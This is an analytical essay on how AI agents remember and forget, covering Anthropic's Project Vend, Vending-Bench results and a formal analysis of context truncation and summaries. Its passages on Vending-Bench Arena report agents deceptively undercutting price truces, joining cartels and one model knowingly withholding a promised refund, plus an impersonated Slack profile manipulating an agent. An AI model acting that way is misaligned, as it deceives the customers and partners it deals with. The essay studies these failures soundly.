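In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It received a customer database, a tool for setting reminders, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links and collect money before placing an order, so it no longer had to rely on a customer's promise to pay.

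Anthropic also added procedures to Claudius's prompt. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius was supposed to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes and compares such procedures to institutional memory. A checklist in a prompt restrains an agent somewhat, though the agent can still ignore it.

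Another change was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which banned prices with a profit margin below 50 per cent and required Claudius to get approval for every financial decision. The shop then kept to its discount policy more closely, with discounts falling by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but it gave money away in other forms. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale.

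The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London. It is hard to say how much of this was due to better records, because the models, prompts and tools also changed and customers had grown tired of asking for deals.

Claudius could still make commitments it shouldn't. It and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the new CEO agent "Big Dawg", as a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. A complete record of the vote would have prevented this mistake only if Claudius had checked it.

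### Did the agents fail because their windows filled up?

Andon had tested shopkeeping in a simulation before opening the real shop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the test, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and has the machine restocked. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

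At each step the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It can also write, read and delete entries in three memory stores: a scratchpad, a store that files each entry under a key, and a database it can search by meaning.

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, in which it declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

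Most breakdowns began with an email giving an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine. When this failed, it started trying to fix a problem that didn't exist, although it only had to wait. This looks like a failure of judgment, since the agent had the date but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits were not to blame, because sales did not stop when the window filled up. They give these averages for each model, in simulated days:

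| Model | Sales stop | Window is full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.167 between the date an agent's context window fills and the date the agent breaks down, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. The calculation is correct, but the result depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't show that full windows cause breakdowns either, because an agent that writes less per simulated day could reach both dates later for that reason alone.

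The dates are evidence against the explanation that agents fail only because their input keeps getting longer. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the window had filled and the input had stopped growing. The paper's abstract also suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", but that doesn't follow from the dates. An agent starts losing old text only once its window is full, and the loss may do no harm until the agent needs the lost text, perhaps weeks later.

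Changing the size of the context window is a better test of whether lost text was the main problem. If it was, a larger window should help. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. However, this was one small model with five runs per setting. The agents used their memory tools about equally often at all three sizes, but agents didn't always benefit from having the tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back.

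ZenML reports that Andon saw the worst breakdowns before developers began training models for long contexts. Difficulty with long histories may therefore have contributed to the breakdowns, even if agents didn't fail at the moment their context windows filled.

Newer models do much better on the successor test, though its scores aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* explains that the software trims the history at 69,000 tokens and that the agent can keep notes and set reminders. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon estimates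 that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results alone show little about why an agent succeeds. On this test, an agent can raise its score by breaking promises.

### Truces and refunds

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents sell in the same market and can email, trade with and pay one another. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in a July 2026 round. According to TechFeed, each knew that its rivals were AI systems but not which models.

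Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, describes agents that were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Sol is very unlikely to have forgotten the agreement, since its new price was exactly one cent below the agreed minimum.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Because these are counts rather than rates, they don't show which model was least likely to keep a given agreement. Some of the agreements also deserved to be broken, since customers pay less when a seller leaves a cartel. At one point Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law.

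A promised refund is a better test of whether an agent keeps its word. In an earlier simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then knowingly withheld the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception the company had seen in earlier models. It still joined price cartels, though less often than they did, and it performed worse on the test.

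The accounts of these games don't compare agents with different memories, so they can't show how many promises an agent would break through forgetting. The 2025 experiment varied the window, but it measured business results, not promises. In a direct test, an agent could make the same promise in every run, and researchers could delete it from the history in half of the runs before it fell due, much as Chen did with rules. Broken promises in the runs where the text remained would show how often the agent knowingly breaks its word. Any additional broken promises in the other runs would be due to forgetting.

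### What a record of a promise needs

A shopkeeping agent could record its commitments in a customer database like the one Claudius received. These two entries are invented, but they cover what went wrong in the cases above:

| | A refund | The end of discount codes |
|---|---|---|
| To whom | The buyer's account, with the order number | All customers |
| About what | Return $2.50 to the card used | Issue no new codes, but honor existing ones |
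| Until when | Pay by Friday | Until the owner reviews prices on September 1 |
| Who may release the agent | The buyer | The owner |

The record has to identify the other person by something harder to copy than a name. Andon's agents originally saw only the names of Slack users. Someone made a profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human still had to approve the purchase.

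An entry recording a promise should state the exact terms, including any limits. "Ben has store credit" would be true but too vague to act on, because it leaves out how much he has and whether he has paid for it. The entry should also link to the original message, so that the agent or its owner can check that the promise was really made. Claudius's notes described a meeting with security that never took place, so they would have failed this check.

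An agent can use a date to work out when a promise falls due or lapses, and a reminder can bring the promise up at the right time. Without a date, the agent might honor a Happy Hour price months later, or drop a policy it was supposed to keep until the next review.

Only the person a commitment protects may release the agent from it. A promised refund protects the buyer, so only the buyer can waive it. If the owner blocks payment because the shop can't afford it, the shop still owes the buyer the money. A ban on discounts protects the owner's profits, so the owner can lift it, but a customer who wants a discount can't. If Claudius could release itself from the ban whenever someone gave it a good reason, the next persuasive customer could end the policy.

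The agent also has to see the entry before it acts. The software could display it whenever that customer writes or the agent is about to issue a code, instead of relying on the agent to search its notes. A record alone wouldn't have made Opus 4.6 refund the Snickers bar, but the software could have used one to send the money without requiring the agent to decide again.

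## Truncation, summaries and retrieval tested against the conditions on memory

The method an agent's software uses to cut information determines whether the agent only loses information or does worse because of what it keeps. The examples, proofs and calculations below apply Geanakoplos's conditions to language models, which he did not write about, and are new except where they name a source. At first, they assume that the agent takes its context at face value and so infers nothing from what is missing.

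### Keeping the newest messages that fit

Suppose a conversation has two messages, each either short (one token) or long (two tokens), and the window has room for two tokens. The software starts with the newest message and works backward until a message doesn't fit. If the first letter stands for the newest message, the agent's possibility sets are:

P(SS) = {SS}, P(SL) = {SS, SL}, P(LS) = P(LL) = {LS, LL}

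After SL, only the newest message survives. An agent that knew the budget could work out that the older message was long, because a short one would have fitted. The face-value agent doesn't, so its sets {SS} and {SS, SL} overlap and its information is not partitional.

The agent still meets all three conditions. So does any agent whose software works this way, regardless of the budget or the number and length of the messages. Let k(ω) be the number of messages that survive in state ω. Then P(ω) contains every state with the same k(ω) newest messages as ω.

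- **Nondelusion:** ω has the same newest messages as itself, so it belongs to P(ω).
- **Knowing that you know:** If ω′ is in P(ω), its k(ω) newest messages are the same as those in ω and take up the same space. They therefore survive in ω′ too, possibly with some older ones. Any state that matches ω′ on all its surviving messages also matches ω on these, so P(ω′) lies inside P(ω).
- **Nested information:** The agent always remembers from the newest message backward, so its memory is ordered.

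By Theorem 1, this agent does at least as well on average with the surviving messages as it would if it had lost the whole conversation. It can still lose useful information. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that early constraints disappear while recent text of little value stays.

An agent can also lose information that it only needs later. In an example from *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026), two histories have the same current value, X, but the previous value was A in one and B in the other. If the user then withdraws X, an agent that kept only X can't tell which value to restore. More generally, *KVMem* (2026) points out that when two histories produce the same summary, the agent can't recover the difference between them from the summary alone.

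Software that always cuts the same items, such as everything before the last five turns, leaves the agent with a partition. The assistant's software did this when it deleted Monday's conversation regardless of what it contained.

### Small changes that break the guarantee

Removing more text than necessary each time, in order to truncate less often, can violate knowing that you know. Suppose the window holds three tokens, and whenever the conversation exceeds that, the software trims it to the newest messages that fit in two. Three messages arrive, and the first letter again stands for the newest:

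- In SLL, the two long messages exceed the limit, so the software drops the older one. The short message then fits, and the agent ends up with the newest two messages.
- In SLS, the first two messages fit. The third exceeds the limit, and only the newest message survives the trimming.

In SLL the agent considers SLS possible, but in SLS it would know less, because it would have lost the middle message. Which messages remain depends on when the software last trimmed the conversation, which in turn depends on the lengths of messages that are gone.

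A bet can exploit this. Suppose the eight states are equally likely, and the bet pays 3 in SLS, costs 2 in SLL and SSL, and pays nothing otherwise. In SLL the agent expects to gain 1/2, so it accepts and loses 2. In SLS it expects to lose 1/4, so it declines a bet it would have won. It also declines in SSL, where it still has both short messages. It therefore loses 1/4 on average, while an agent with no information would decline and lose nothing.

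Few real decisions depend on the lengths of old messages, so this loss poses little practical danger, but it shows that the guarantee has limits. A budget set as a fraction of the history's length, like the one in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), can cause the same failure even if the software prioritizes the newest messages.

Software can also violate nestedness if it skips a message too long to fit and keeps an older, shorter one instead. With room for two tokens, the agent would keep the newest and oldest messages in SLS but the newest two in SSS. Its possibility sets would be {SSS, SLS} in the first case and {SSS, SSL} in the second, which overlap without either containing the other.

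### Choosing what to keep by its content

A summary usually selects by content. Suppose an assistant asks for permission to delete two folders, and the summary records approvals because they allow work to continue, but leaves out refusals. Write A for an approval and R for a refusal:

P(AA) = {AA}, P(AR) = {AA, AR}, P(RA) = {AA, RA}, P(RR) = {AA, AR, RA, RR}

These sets are the same as the good-news agent's, so they are not nested. With the payoffs from that agent's bet, the assistant would lose 1/8 on average and would do better if the software deleted the summary.

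A summary can also violate nondelusion by stating something too firmly. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that nothing requires memory-compression methods to preserve how certain a claim was, so they tend to remove hedges as padding. If a summary changes "the user probably approved" to "the user approved" when the user had in fact refused, an assistant that believes the summary rules out the true state.

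Retrieval by similarity can produce the good-news sets too. If a search for "approved folders" finds messages that grant permission but misses refusals worded as "leave that one alone", the assistant is in the same position as with the summary. If the number of results is also limited, so that the search returns only the first approval it finds, the assistant violates knowing that you know as well as nestedness. After RA it knows that the user approved the second folder, and it considers AA possible. But in AA the search would have returned only the first approval, so the assistant would not have known about the second.

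For an agent that draws no conclusions from gaps, the examples compare as follows. The last row drops that assumption.

| How the agent forgets | Nondelusion | Knows what it knows | Nested | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software always cuts the same items | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software keeps the newest messages that fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same, but trims more than it needs to | Yes | No | Yes | No |
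| Same, but skips long messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Summary or search keeps every approval and no refusals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Search returns only the first approval | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent treats silence as proof that there was no rule | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### A summary that mentions no rule

The last row is the most dangerous for an assistant with an inbox. Suppose users give a rule against deleting half the time, and summaries keep 17 per cent of rules, the average that Wang and colleagues measured. The probability that there was a rule, given a summary that mentions none, is:

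(0.5 × 0.83) / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5) = 0.415 / 0.915 ≈ 0.45

The lack of a mention in the summary is therefore weak evidence, and a reader who knows how often summaries fail lowers the probability only from 50 to 45 per cent. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this reasoning in general terms, as a belief averaged over all the histories that could have produced the same summary.

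Suppose deleting the emails scores 1 if there was no rule and −5 if there was one, while leaving them alone scores 0. The table compares three ways of reading the silent summary.

| What the reader concludes from silence | Probability of a rule | Expects from deleting | Decision | Average result over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary may have dropped a rule | 45% | −1.72 | Leaves the emails | 0 |
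| Nothing | 50% | −2 | Leaves the emails | 0 |
| There was no rule | 0% | +1 | Deletes | −1.58 |

Only the third reader deletes. It wrongly treats the task as having no rule whenever the summary dropped one, which happens in 41.5 per cent of all tasks, and it would do better without reading the summary. Because the other two never delete, they miss the average gain of 0.5 that an assistant with a perfect memory would get by deleting whenever there was no rule.

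The second reader loses nothing here by ignoring the fact that the summary doesn't mention a rule, but only because summaries omit so many rules. At these payoffs, deleting makes sense when the probability of a rule is below one in six. The lack of a mention makes the probability that low only if summaries keep more than 80 per cent of rules. If they kept 98 per cent, the first reader would put the probability at about 2 per cent and rightly delete, while the second still wouldn't.

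The right inference also depends on how many times the software has compacted the history. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 unusual project constraints, such as never using a popular caching program, in an 88-turn conversation. Of these, 91 per cent survived one compaction, 62 per cent survived two and 46 per cent survived three. At those rates, if the compacted history mentioned no rule, the chance that there had been one would be 8 per cent after one compaction, 28 per cent after two and 35 per cent after three. The first reader would delete after one compaction but not after two.

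### Which reader a language model resembles

A model can admit that it lacks information when asked about it, but fail to notice missing information when asked to continue a task. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a short summary and then asked it about particular facts. It answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, said that it lacked the information for the other 60 per cent, and invented nothing. But after losing project constraints, it carried on confidently and violated them. A question about a drug identifies the fact the model needs, whereas a request to continue the work gives no sign that a constraint is missing.

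Models also have trouble finding gaps for themselves. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the lines removed from a document when given both the original and the edited copy. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers added lines instead, it scored nearly 99.5. Newer models may do better, but an agent after compaction has a harder task because it no longer has the original for comparison.

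### What each repair changes

Pinning rules in a list outside the summary makes the absence of a rule better evidence that none existed. The separate list that Wang and colleagues tested caught 83 per cent of rules about actions in chat histories. If the list contains no rule, the probability that there was one is about 15 per cent, just low enough for the first reader to delete. The third reader benefits more, with its average result rising from −1.58 to +0.08, because it assumes that no listed rule means no rule existed, and this is now usually correct.

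Pinning a rule does not by itself make an agent's information nested. If there are two possible rules and the agent ignores missing entries, it still has the same sets as the good-news agent. A form with a line for every kind of rule, filled in with "none" when the user gave none, would solve this, because the agent would then have an entry to learn from whether or not the user gave a rule.

An explicit list of omissions can alert an agent to information it no longer has. When Fu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores improved by 35.7 per cent on average. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, observes that a model checking a note can't add such placeholders, because it would already have to know where the gaps were. Compaction software is better placed to add them, since it can compare the summary with the full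 history before discarding the history.

The list must also be specific. An assistant that read "Omitted: an instruction about deletion" would know not to delete, even without the exact words. But in the example with two folders, "Omitted: the answer about the second folder" would not be enough for an assistant that didn't know the summary drops only refusals. It would still think approval was as likely as not, though it would know that an answer existed and could look for it.

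Asking the user recovers the lost information itself, if the user remembers it. With the original 17 per cent retention, the expected gain from asking and then following the answer is 0.55 for the first reader and 0.5 for the second. Each should ask if the loss from asking is smaller than its expected gain. The third never asks, because it is certain that there was no rule. An assistant that treats silence as proof that no rule existed can benefit from the user's memory only if it has a pinned rule, a list of omissions or a fixed requirement to ask.

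### Bets against language models

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether an opponent can profit from a language model's forgetting. The closest evidence comes from models that answer related questions in separate conversations, with no shared memory.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, their answers allowed one in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When all the questions came in one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

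Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the guaranteed profits. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in an independent session. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. An opponent could buy bets on the separate ranges, sell one on the combined range, and make about one cent per dollar staked whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against gpt-oss-120b to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed any bets, so these profits are hypothetical and serve as a measure of inconsistency.

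When gpt-oss-120b answered all 14 questions about a stock together, the profit almost disappeared. The model had the same price history in every session and had forgotten nothing, so this doesn't show that missing memory caused the profit. Asking about an event together with its opposite made the answers more consistent, but asking about two less closely related events together made them less consistent. The benefit seems to come more from seeing the right questions together than from sharing a conversation.

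A model can also be exploitable for reasons unrelated to memory. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that a model which predicts its training text perfectly can still give the same claim different probabilities in two contexts. This can happen, for instance, when people who write in one language tend to believe the claim and people who write in another don't. An opponent could then sell the model a bet in one language and buy it back more cheaply in the other.

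Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, provide a formula that could connect forgetting with losses. For a yes-or-no question, let D be the difference between an agent's present probability and the average of those it expects to have later. Under their betting rules, an opponent can take at most this share of the agent's wealth with certainty:

D / (1 + D)

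Suppose an assistant knows on Monday that there is a rule, and the summary has a 17 per cent chance of keeping it. On Wednesday the assistant will still be certain of the rule if the summary kept it, and will otherwise think it 45 per cent likely that there is one. Its expected probability on Wednesday is therefore 0.55, so D is 0.45 and the opponent could take up to 31 per cent of its wealth. This assistant is the first reader, which interprets the summary correctly. Like the spaghetti diner, it is exposed because the opponent still knows what the assistant knew on Monday.

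The formula assumes that the agent accepts any bet it considers fair, and Theorem 1 assumes that it picks the action with the highest expected payoff. A language model might not do either; for example, it might put the probability of a rule at 45 per cent and delete the emails anyway. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that a model's stated probabilities may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. In their tests, mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent made the forecasts less consistent, so a model's choices can depend on more than the states it considers possible.

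Models can also reason badly from information they still have. Filbry and colleagues found that models often updated their probabilities incorrectly when they answered without first reasoning, although recent models with reasoning switched on came close to the exact answers in simple problems. An experiment on forgetting would therefore need a comparison group that keeps the evidence, as in the test suggested earlier for a shopkeeping agent's promises. The opponent would also have to fix its offers in advance, using only what the agent had seen.
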